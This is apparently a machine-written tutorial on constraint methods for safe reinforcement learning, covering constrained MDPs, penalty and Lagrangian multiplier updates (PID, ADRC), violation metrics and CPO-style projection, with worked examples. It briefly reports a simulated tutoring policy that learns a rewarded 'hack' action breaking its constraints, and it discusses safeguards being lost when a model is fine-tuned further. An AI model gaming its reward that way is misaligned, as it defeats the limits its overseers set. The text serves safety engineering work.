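# Constraint methods for training when the loss favours crossing a safety boundary: which ones hold

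## When the training loss favours crossing a safety boundary

Constraint methods are training techniques that keep a machine-learning system's unsafe behaviour within a limit while the system learns a task. Engineers apply them to robots that must not strike people, power-grid controllers that must keep voltage within a range, and language models that must not give dangerous answers. The methods exist because safety and task performance often conflict, and a system can improve its score by exceeding the safety limit. Most of the theory comes from safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety limits. Developers of language models have since borrowed it.

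### Loss, reward, cost and limit

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network performs its task, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Because only the loss determines the direction of these changes, they lead towards unsafe behaviour if that behaviour lowers the loss.

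In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each state of the environment. An episode is one run from start to finish. Training raises the expected total reward, which is the same as lowering a loss equal to minus that total.

Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number alongside the reward, the cost, which records only unsafe behaviour. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the cost is by default 1 at each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Designers choose a limit, the highest cost they will allow. The safety boundary is where the cost equals the limit, and a policy is feasible if its cost is at or below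 the limit.

The standard model that joins these parts is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give its general form; with a single cost it reads:

maximise R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost for taking action a in state s at time t, and d is the limit. E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

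Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward because a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies to every task, so designers can reuse it. They also consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour to the cost function, since somebody has to write that function and a badly written one yields an unsafe agent. They reply that designers can use human feedback to train a cost function just as they can to train a reward function. That is fair, but the difficulty remains. A constraint limits only the measured cost, so even a method that works well does not limit harm that the cost function fails to record.

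### Gradient conflict

In *CRAX*, a newer set of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted the paths of two agents through an arena with scattered hazard zones, where agents earn reward by reaching goals. They trained one agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that here ignored the cost. It went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. They trained the other with CRPO, which switches to lowering the cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit. That agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals.

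Staying safe reduced the score by about 6% in that case, but the reduction can be far larger. *MC-CPO* (2026) reports on a simulated tutoring system with an action labelled "hack" that earns reward while breaking the teaching constraints. Unconstrained training produced a policy that chose this action almost all the time, with a return of 0.999 and violations in nearly every episode. Constrained training drove the action's probability towards zero and ended with a return of 0.600, the theoretical value for the safe policy in that environment.

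Whether a training step that improves the reward also makes the system less safe depends on two gradients, g for the expected reward and h for the expected cost. Their inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A small step of size α along g changes the expected cost by about α⟨g, h⟩, so the step raises the cost when the inner product is positive. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this case, ⟨g, h⟩ > 0, as gradient conflict. When training minimises a loss instead, the loss gradient points the opposite way from g, so conflict means that its inner product with h is negative.

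Papers differ on whether the cost gradient points towards higher or lower cost. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) defines conflict as an angle of more than 90 degrees between the reward and cost gradients. It adds the two vectors to form an update, so its cost vector must point towards lower cost. This is the same condition as an angle of less than 90 degrees when the cost gradient points towards higher cost.

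Suppose a policy has two weights, a reward gradient of (2, 1) and a cost gradient of (1, 0). The inner product of the gradients is 2, so the objectives conflict. A step of 0.01 along the reward gradient raises the reward by about 0.05 and the cost by about 0.02. A step of 0.01 along (0, 1) raises the reward by 0.01 and leaves the cost unchanged. The policy can therefore still improve safely despite the conflict, but plain gradient descent takes the steepest improvement, which is unsafe.

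Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy that would be best without a cost limit d breaks that limit, then every policy that is best within it has a cost of exactly d. This suggests that the conflict does not fade as training goes on. The argument mixes two policies. Suppose the limit is 25, a proposed optimum has cost 20 and reward 10, and the best unconstrained policy has cost 60 and reward 18. Using the unconstrained policy in one episode out of eight, and the proposed one in the rest, raises the average cost to 25, still within the limit, and the average reward to 11. The proposed policy was therefore not optimal, and the same argument rules out any policy whose cost is below the limit.

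The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it considers all stationary policies, which are those that do not change over time. A neural network that cannot represent the best policy may converge elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason to expect well-trained systems to end up close to the boundary. Where the limit binds at a smooth optimum, the reward gradient is a positive multiple of the cost gradient, so to first order any change that increases reward also pushes cost over the limit.

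### A problem small enough to solve by hand

A single weight is enough to show most of this:

minimise (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1

The loss is (x − 3)², and the cost, x, must not exceed 1. The loss is lowest at x = 3, where it is zero, but the limit moves the solution to x = 1, on the boundary, where the loss is 4. At x = 1, the gradient of the loss, 2(x − 3), is −4 and the gradient of the cost is 1. Their inner product is −4, so the two gradients conflict.

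The multiplier of 4 is also the rate at which the loss falls per unit of further movement at the boundary, so a penalty must add at least 4 per unit to stop the movement. Kushwaha and colleagues also use "multiplier" for the weight on the cost in a Lagrangian method. A high multiplier at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

If the penalty is too small, say 2 per unit of violation, training minimises (x − 3)² + 2·max(0, x − 1). Beyond the boundary, the gradient of this sum is 2(x − 3) + 2, which is zero at x = 2. Training therefore converges to x = 2, halfway between the limit and the unconstrained answer. No error message appears, because the optimiser has correctly minimised the sum, which is 3 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 1.

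Designers can raise the penalty for crossing the boundary, but Ray and colleagues point out that they have no way to work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may stop the agent from learning anything.

Deep learning developers often penalise the constrained quantity itself rather than its excess over the limit, a further weakness that *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) examines at length. In the small problem this means minimising (x − 3)² + c·x, whose solution is x = 3 − c/2. A coefficient of 2 gives x = 2, a coefficient of 4 gives the right answer, x = 1, and a coefficient of 6 gives x = 0, which is safer than required and has a loss of 9. The coefficient sets the relative importance of safety and the task, so developers control the level of safety only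 indirectly. In one of the paper's examples, a search for the coefficient that would set half of a network's weights to zero took seven full training runs.

The small problem is also easy for penalty methods because its loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl. Ramirez and colleagues give a non-convex example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For a limit of 0.5, the correct answer is x = π/6. If the penalty is proportional to sin x, any coefficient below 1 sends the solution to π/2, far over the limit, and any coefficient above 1 sends it to 0. No coefficient produces π/6. A penalty on only the excess over the limit does produce it, but the coefficient must be above about 1.73, even though anything above about 0.58 makes π/6 a local minimum. This is the kind of reason their criticism doesn't extend to penalties on violations alone.

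Their remaining objection concerns accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit, and loosening it is visible. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpful ones, without any record of that tradeoff.

### Three moments at which a constraint can hold

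A method can keep a system within its safety boundary during training, at the end of training, or after further training without the constraint. A method that succeeds at one of these points may fail at the others.

Safety *during training* requires every policy the agent tries to stay within the limit. On the small problem, plain gradient steps of size 0.1 starting from x = 0 reach 0.6 and then 1.08, crossing the boundary at the second step. Such a crossing matters when training itself can do damage. Ray and colleagues focused on safety during learning because they expected problems of human–AI interaction to move reinforcement learning out of simulators and into the real world.

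If the constraint has to hold *at the end of training*, only the finished policy counts. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explicitly adopts this standard and assumes that training takes place in simulation or a controlled setting, where violations do no harm. Both positions are reasonable, but a reader comparing papers has to know which one a result belongs to, because a run can end at x = 1 after many excursions to x = 2.

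*After later training* covers what happens when somebody trains the finished system further without the constraint. If training on the small problem resumes from the correct solution, x = 1, without the limit and with a step size of 0.1, the first step moves x to 1.4. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after k steps that distance is 2 × 0.8ᵏ. By the fourth step x has passed 2, where the weak penalty settled, and after 14 steps it is within 0.1 of 3.

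Whether a multiplier, a projection or a barrier produced x = 1, the slope there is still 4. In this problem the constraint was part of the training procedure and is not stored in the weight. Real networks, by contrast, have billions of weights, and later training usually has a different loss. That loss may or may not pull towards the forbidden region, and how strongly it pulls has to be measured by experiment.

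*MC-CPO*, the tutoring study, includes a related case. One of its comparison systems was trained without constraints and uses a filter to block unsafe actions only during evaluation. The policy still chooses the "hack" action with a probability close to 1, so the system is safe only while the filter is in place.

### How to measure whether the limit held

*Final cost* is the expected cost of the finished policy. Researchers estimate it by running the policy repeatedly. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, average the cost over 128 episodes and call a policy safe if the result is below 25. Final cost does not measure the cost incurred during training.

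*Violation rate* is the share of training episodes in which the cost exceeds the limit, as defined in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026). *CSPO* (2026) instead counts the epochs (rounds of training) in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, and it starts counting only after the first 30% of the training budget. A run that exceeded the limit only before then would have a violation rate of zero by this measure.

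*Cost regret* adds up the size of the violations over the whole of training. With πₖ for the policy at training iteration k, and K iterations in all, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, define it for a single cost as:

cost regret = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

The max keeps only the positive part of each difference. This matters because extra caution in one episode does not undo a crash in the one before. If a run on the small problem alternates between x = 1.5 and x = 0.5 for four steps, the plain differences from the limit are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. They sum to zero, the score of a perfectly safe run, while the cost regret is 1. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows that most earlier guarantees for Lagrangian-type algorithms used the plain sum, so an algorithm that was unsafe in every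 second episode could satisfy them.

Ray and colleagues prefer a different summary, the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of time steps. They reason that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether or not the total exceeds a limit. They concede that a run with wild swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. On the small problem, the alternating run has the same average cost as a run that stays at x = 1 throughout. Cost regret is the better measure of whether a constraint held.

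*Safety probability* is the share of episodes that the agent completes with zero cost. Wagner and colleagues introduced it for tasks where even one unsafe event is unacceptable. It is much stricter than the violation rate when the limit is positive. With a limit of 25, for example, an episode with a cost of 10 counts as compliant for the violation rate but unsafe for the safety probability.

These measures can rank the same methods differently. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a simulated walking robot. One exceeded its limit in 18.4% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and the other in 35.6%, by about 6 each time. The average excess over all episodes was therefore about 2.2 for both. Which method is safer depends on whether one large violation does more harm than two small ones, which can't be determined from a summary statistic.

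### Average limits and zero limits

The CMDP formula limits the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. A policy with a cost of 10 in nine out of ten episodes and 160 in the tenth averages 25, which satisfies a limit of 25. The main safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit for every policy used in training, but the paper states that a single episode may still exceed it. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of failure, ignoring discounting, so a limit of 0.01 allows one failure in a hundred episodes.

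If costs are never negative, limiting the expected cost to zero rules out violations altogether, except for events of probability zero. A policy with a positive chance p of incurring a cost of at least some positive amount m would have an average cost of at least p × m, which is more than zero, because no negative costs could offset it. Wagner and colleagues use this to express a hard constraint in the ordinary CMDP form. They consider positive limits suitable for soft constraints such as battery use or wear, but a mistake where any cost means a catastrophe.

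The guarantee applies to the true average cost, which nobody can observe. A policy that violates the constraint once in a hundred episodes has about a 60% chance of completing 50 test episodes without a violation. A measured cost of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially against the rare failures that a zero limit is meant to exclude.

### The families of methods

A fixed penalty adds the cost to the loss, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses beforehand. Lagrangian methods adjust that weight during training, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Trust-region methods keep each update close to the current policy, where local estimates of reward and cost are reliable, and their safe versions look for an update that also respects the limit. Projection replaces an update or a set of weights that breaks the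 limit with the nearest one that satisfies it. A log barrier adds a term to the objective that grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit from inside. A control barrier function is a function of the system's state that restricts each action so that the state stays in a safe set. A safety filter replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out, and it can use any test to identify them.

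These methods all work only while someone applies them. Two other families, used mainly in language models, address what happens afterwards. Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge or abilities, and a relearning test then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) to see how much returns. Tamper-resistance methods prepare a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning by someone else. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train their published weights further.

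## Lagrangian methods: raising the price of a violation until it stops

Lagrangian methods replace the fixed penalty coefficient with a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, describe the approach as easy to implement and safe once training has converged. They note that its main drawback is that it does not guarantee that policies produced during training are safe, because the multiplier may be too low at any moment.

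### The Lagrangian and its two updates

For a policy π with expected reward R(π), expected cost C(π) and limit d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is deducted per unit of cost. Training looks for a saddle point, where the policy maximises L given λ and λ minimises L given the policy. If the policy breaks the limit, L falls as λ rises, so minimising over λ increases the penalty for the violation. If the cost is below the limit, the minimising λ is zero and the penalty disappears.

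In practice the algorithm takes small steps on both. With θ for the weights of the policy, and α and η for the two step sizes, the updates are

θ ← θ + α(∇R − λ∇C)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The max stops the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for incurring cost.

The small problem from the previous section, minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, shows the behaviour of this scheme. Because the problem minimises a loss, the penalty enters with a plus sign, and the Lagrangian is (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1). With a step size of 0.1 for x and 0.5 for the multiplier, the updates are

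x ← x − 0.1·(2(x − 3) + λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5·(x − 1))

Both updates use the values from the previous step. Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0 gives:

| Step | x | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 1.71 |
| 12 | 1.69 | 4.37 |
| 17 | 0.90 | 5.24 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 4.60 |
| 31 | 1.02 | 3.61 |
| 36 | 1.12 | 3.79 |

When x first crosses the limit, at step 2, the multiplier is still zero. That violation raises it only to 0.04, far too small to offset the loss's slope of about −3, so x keeps rising and peaks near 2.18 at step 7. The multiplier passes its correct value, 4, at step 12. But x is still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising, to 5.24 at step 17. By then x has fallen below 1, and the excessive multiplier pushes it down to 0.63. Each cycle takes about 29 steps and is roughly a tenth the size of the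 one before, so x eventually settles at 1 and the multiplier at 4, but first x spends 15 consecutive steps over the limit.

### Why the multiplier acts late

Writing out the multiplier after K updates explains the delay. As long as it has not hit its floor at zero,

λ_K = λ₀ + η Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, minus past slack, which makes it an integral controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used this to explain the oscillations they saw in training. The total keeps growing as long as the cost exceeds its limit, so in a steady oscillation the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, after the cost does. They found this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

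The formula also implies a minimum total violation during training. On the small problem, the multiplier has to rise from 0 to 4, and each unit of violation adds 0.5 to it, so the violations must add up to at least 8, whatever path x takes. The actual cost regret is about 11.6, because later slack lowers the multiplier and further violations have to raise it again.

Changing the multiplier's step size does not solve this. A step size of 0.1 removes the oscillation, but x peaks at about 2.55 and the cost regret is 40. At 2 or more, the oscillation no longer dies out. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that training may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

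### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored the cost in the arena example. The software libraries OmniSafe and SafePO both provide it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of steps, often 20,000, and the program records the average episode cost, Ĉ.
2. The program updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)). SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives a starting value of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a limit of 25. If the average cost is 50, the rule raises the multiplier to 0.876.
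3. For each recorded action, the program estimates two advantages. The reward advantage A_r is how much more reward the action brought than the policy would earn on average from that state, and A_c is the same for cost. It combines them as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). With a multiplier of 0.876, reward gets a weight of 0.53 and cost a weight of 0.47.
4. PPO makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive combined advantage and lowering that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20%, which keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data.
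5. The program updates the networks that predict future reward and cost, and the next round begins.

Dividing by 1 + λ in the third step keeps a large multiplier from changing the weights too much, but it also leaves almost no learning signal from the reward when the multiplier is very large. At λ = 100, a common cap in PID versions, the reward has a weight of about 1%.

The delay depends partly on whether an implementation updates the multiplier before or after the policy. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* describes the multiplier update as coming after the policy update, but the code outline on the same page puts it before. If it comes after, a violation in one batch affects the policy only from the next batch on. The code also passes the multiplier's gradient to an optimiser, which may rescale the step, so the actual rise can differ from the formula. The update order and the optimiser are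 both worth checking before comparing multiplier curves from two libraries.

Adjusting the multiplier automatically works better than guessing a fixed value. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the reward and cost of agents trained with a wide range of fixed multipliers. The best fixed value varied between tasks with no evident pattern. With a cost limit of 25, the automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two of four navigation tasks and beat it on the other two. They attribute this to learning proceeding very differently when the multiplier changes during training.

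### The PID correction

Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy for a sluggish integral controller, which is to add a term proportional to the current error and another that depends on its rate of change. The result is a proportional–integral–derivative, or PID, controller:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current excess, C − d, and I is the running total of Δ, floored at zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is essentially the ordinary update with step size K_I.

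The proportional term responds to a violation at once and shrinks as the violation shrinks. On the small problem, adding K_P = 2 and changing nothing else lowers the peak of x from 2.18 to 1.89 and removes the oscillation. x stays within 0.1 of the limit from step 18, compared with step 39 for the plain method. The cost regret falls from about 11.6 to 8.

But it can't fall below 8. At the solution the excess is zero and the cost has stopped changing, so the running total alone has to hold the multiplier at 4. PID control removes the extra violations caused by oscillation, but not those needed to build up the multiplier from zero. A higher starting value helps, but x can still overshoot. If the plain method starts at x = 0 with the correct multiplier, 4, the multiplier falls while x is below the limit, and x still overshoots to 1.44.

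The derivative term responds to a rising cost even below the limit, so it can raise the multiplier before any violation occurs. In one of the robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that it removed the initial overshoot. They also found that a faster integral term alone could suppress the oscillations, but this lowered rewards because the multiplier then jumped between extremes. Proportional control kept rewards high over a wide range of integral settings.

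Later results are more mixed. Across four tasks with five random seeds each, OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports large cost extremes for PPO-Lagrangian and markedly smaller ones with PID. In 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, Spoor and colleagues found that neither update was consistently better. They tested only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so their result is weak evidence about what careful tuning could achieve, but it does show that a common default setting isn't reliably an improvement. Choosing coefficients appears to be even harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tried a range of coefficients and tracked the limits relatively stably only within a narrow range of values, such as K_I = 0.001.

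Some newer methods use a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty applies where the danger is. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillation worse. The network may penalise safe states because they resemble nearby hazards, and as the policy moves to other states, the network may lose penalties that are still needed. The paper's remedy includes an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty and damps the oscillation much as a proportional term does.

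### The ADRC correction

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering, to the multiplier. The controller aims for a target that moves smoothly from the initial cost to the limit, rather than trying to reach the limit immediately. If the initial policy is unsafe, this deliberately allows violations early on, by a shrinking margin. An observer continually estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything except the multiplier, including the reward and sampling noise. The controller adds this estimate to the multiplier to cancel the effect.

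After substitution, the ADRC update has the same form as PID, applied to the distance from the moving target. Its three coefficients depend on two control settings and the observer's speed, and the algorithm estimates a safe minimum for that speed from the measured costs. ADRC therefore differs from PID mainly in using a moving target and coefficients that adapt during training.

The paper compared the three updates in PPO with a limit of 25 and five random seeds. In CarButton, a simulated car has to press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles, and in CarCircle it drives around a circular track. The violation rate is the share of training episodes over the limit:

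| Multiplier update | CarButton: violation rate | CarButton: average cost | CarCircle: violation rate | CarCircle: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% ± 19 | 84 ± 40 | 47% ± 20 | 34 ± 20 |
| PID | 85% ± 17 | 69 ± 48 | 53% ± 18 | 31 ± 10 |
| ADRC | 50% ± 17 | 34 ± 6 | 21% ± 13 | 19 ± 9 |

The differences between the plain and PID updates are small compared with the spreads and have opposite signs on the two tasks. The advantage of ADRC is more convincing. If the spreads are standard deviations across the five seeds, ADRC and PID differ by about three standard errors on each task. Still, half of the CarButton episodes broke the limit under ADRC, and the average cost over training stayed above 25.

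The gain also depends on the underlying algorithm. In the same paper's tests on CarButton with DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience, in place of PPO, every multiplier update had a violation rate of about 99% or more. The paper's comparison of plain and PID updates for these two algorithms is doubtful because the same figures appear under CarPush in one table and under CarGoal in another, with the plain and PID rows swapped. The discrepancy doesn't affect the PPO results above.

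ADRC also still needs tuning. On another task, RacecarGoal, changing one control setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though that was still below the 79% for PID. The PID baseline used the same fixed coefficients on every task, so the experiments compare a partly self-adjusting method with one that was not tuned for each task. The theoretical guarantees apply only to a simplified model of how the cost responds to the multiplier, and the paper explicitly does not claim safety in individual episodes.

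### Why a zero limit breaks the scheme

All of these updates need the multiplier to be able to fall as well as rise. If the limit d is zero and costs are never negative, the excess C − d equals the cost, so the plain multiplier can never fall. Under PID, the proportional term still shrinks as the cost falls, but the running total does not.

Wagner and colleagues point out that performance then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. If it is too small, the multiplier may still be too low when training ends, because rare violations barely raise it. Under the plain rule with a step size of 0.035, a policy with an average cost of 0.01 per episode adds only 0.35 to the multiplier in 1,000 updates. If the starting value is too large, or if early violations drive the multiplier up, nothing brings it down, and the agent may never learn the task. A policy that chooses actions partly at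 random often keeps a small chance of a violation, so the multiplier may keep rising even after the behaviour is acceptable.

Both failures appear in their experiments with a limit of zero. On a task in which a simple robot must reach goals among many hazards, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 2.8, but only 47% of its episodes were free of violations. The PID version raised that share to 81%, but its reward was −2.3, so it failed at the task. On a task with a hopping robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a safety probability of 0.58 with a spread of 0.44 across seeds, which means that some runs were almost always safe and others almost never. All these runs used the library's default starting value, so they show that the method is unreliable at a zero limit but don't isolate the effect of the starting value.

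When Wagner and colleagues allowed some cost by raising the limit to 15, the methods they compared became much less safe on the easier tasks and did not earn substantially more reward. Anyone who has to use a Lagrangian method with a zero limit should train from several starting values and compare the finished policies on both reward and safety probability.

### The average policy and the last one

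A proof that a Lagrangian method converges may concern the average of all the policies produced in training or only the last one. The guarantee for the average is easy to derive. Each update raises the multiplier by at least η times the excess, so after K updates

(1/K) Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the average cost over training ends up at or below the limit. But the sum on the left is the plain one that Müller and colleagues criticised, and bounding it doesn't limit the cost of the last policy.

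In the earlier argument about optimal costs, one policy has a cost of 20 and a reward of 10, the other has a cost of 60 and a reward of 18, and the limit is 25. The riskier policy earns 0.2 extra reward per unit of extra cost, so it maximises the Lagrangian when the multiplier is below 0.2, and the cautious policy does when the multiplier is above 0.2. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each multiplier therefore jumps between the two and never settles on a cost of 25. Each use of the riskier policy raises the multiplier by 35η and each use of the cautious one lowers it by 5η, so in the long run there is one risky round for every seven cautious ones. This is the same mixture as in the earlier argument, and it meets the limit exactly on average, but someone who deploys only the last policy gets a cost of either 20 or 60.

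*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of jump in the multiplier. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact minimiser is either zero or the largest permitted value. Small steps reduce these jumps but do not remove the linearity that causes them.

The guarantee for the average applies only if the developer stores the policies from training and draws one at random for each episode. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't work as a substitute, because the resulting network's cost may be far from the average cost. Drawing at random also means deploying the unsafe policies some of the time, which is hard to defend if a single episode can do serious damage.

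The last policy converges only if something damps the oscillation. In the small problem, the curvature of the loss damps it. If the loss were a straight line with the same slope it has at the boundary, −4, the same updates would spiral away from the solution until the multiplier reached its lower bound. A 2023 paper by Ding, Wei and colleagues presents policy-gradient methods whose last iterate converges in constrained Markov decision processes.

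Other proofs rely on step sizes that shrink over time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the conditions for a version with state-dependent multipliers. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, and the multiplier's step size must become negligible compared with the policy's. The squares of a constant step size, such as 0.035, add up to infinity, so a result of this kind does not cover typical training runs.

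Published results often don't distinguish the average over a run from the final policy. Spoor and colleagues, for instance, average reward and cost over the last 5% of training. That is a sensible summary of a noisy run, but it covers many successive policies, and the one saved at the end may be above or below the cost limit.

### Reading the multiplier and cost curves

The most useful diagnostic is a plot of the multiplier and the unsmoothed cost on the same time axis, made separately for each random seed. Averaging over seeds can hide oscillations, because those that are out of step cancel out. Spoor and colleagues found that methods which met the limit on average still produced individual runs that broke it.

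If the cost oscillates and the multiplier oscillates at the same frequency, about a quarter of a cycle behind, the pattern is characteristic of integral control, and adding a proportional term is the first thing to try. If the multiplier instead jumps between zero and very high values while the reward stops improving, its step size is probably too large.

If the multiplier climbs steadily while the cost stays above the limit, it may be rising too slowly, in which case the cost should start to fall as the multiplier grows. If the cost doesn't respond even to a large multiplier, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the cost estimates may be too poor to learn from. Once the multiplier reaches its cap, it becomes a fixed penalty, and further training will not correct the violation.

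The opposite problem is a high multiplier with a cost far below the limit and a low reward. If the limit is positive, the multiplier should fall over the following updates, and a smaller starting value may avoid this in the next run, but if the limit is zero, the multiplier will not fall by itself.

A multiplier near zero early in training is not evidence of safety. On the small problem, it is zero for the first three entries in the table, even though x has already crossed the limit in one of them. An agent that has not yet learned the task may stay within the safety limit only because it hardly moves, and the violations begin once it gets better at earning reward.

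The settings also need rechecking when the reward changes. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correct multiplier ten times larger, so settings that worked before will adjust it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, and learning was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

The final check is to test the saved policy on a new set of episodes, because a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best measured cost is partly picking a lucky measurement. Spoor and colleagues also raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that has to hold. This leaves room for oscillation and for variation between runs, but sacrifices some reward.

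## Projection: correcting each policy update so that it stays within the limit

Projection replaces an update that breaks the limit with the nearest one that satisfies it. It corrects the first violation in full, whereas a multiplier has to build up over many violations. On the small problem, minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, gradient steps of size 0.1 from x = 0 move x to 0.6 and then 1.08. Projection returns x to 1. The next step moves x to 1.4, and projection again returns it to 1, where it stays. The cost regret is zero, compared with about 11.6 for the plain Lagrangian method.

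Each correction at the boundary is 0.4, the step size times the correct multiplier of 4. Projection therefore applies the right penalty at once, but only if the algorithm uses the correct limit. If the limit it uses is 0.1 too high, x settles at 1.1 and violates the constraint permanently. Each further step then adds 0.1 to the cost regret, which exceeds the Lagrangian method's total after about 120 steps.

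A multiplier that used the same wrong limit would also settle at 1.1, so a constant error harms both methods. Random errors harm projection more than the multiplier. If the estimated limit is 1.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, projection sets x to the current estimate, so x breaks the true limit half the time. A multiplier with a small step size averages out most of this noise.

### How CPO computes an update

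Nobody knows the exact cost of a candidate neural network policy without running it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which relies on local estimates instead. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and whose estimated cost is within the limit.

CPO estimates a new policy's cost using the states that the current policy visits. It averages the cost advantage of the actions the new policy would choose in those states, divides the average by 1 − γ, and adds the result to the current policy's cost. The estimate ignores that the new policy will visit different states, so it is reliable only for small policy changes. CPO therefore limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, to a small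 number δ. The policies that meet this limit form the trust region.

Even this problem is too hard to solve for a large network, so CPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic. With g and h for the reward and cost gradients, as before, it chooses the change in the weights, Δθ, that solves

maximise ⟨g, Δθ⟩

subject to C(πₖ) − d + ⟨h, Δθ⟩ ≤ 0

and ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

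F is the Fisher information matrix, which converts a change in weights into an approximate divergence. One update goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy, and the program estimates g, h, F and the excess cost, C(πₖ) − d, from the recorded episodes.
2. The program checks whether any step in the trust region satisfies the linearised limit. The largest possible cost reduction is √(2δ·hᵀF⁻¹h), so no such step exists if the excess is greater than that.
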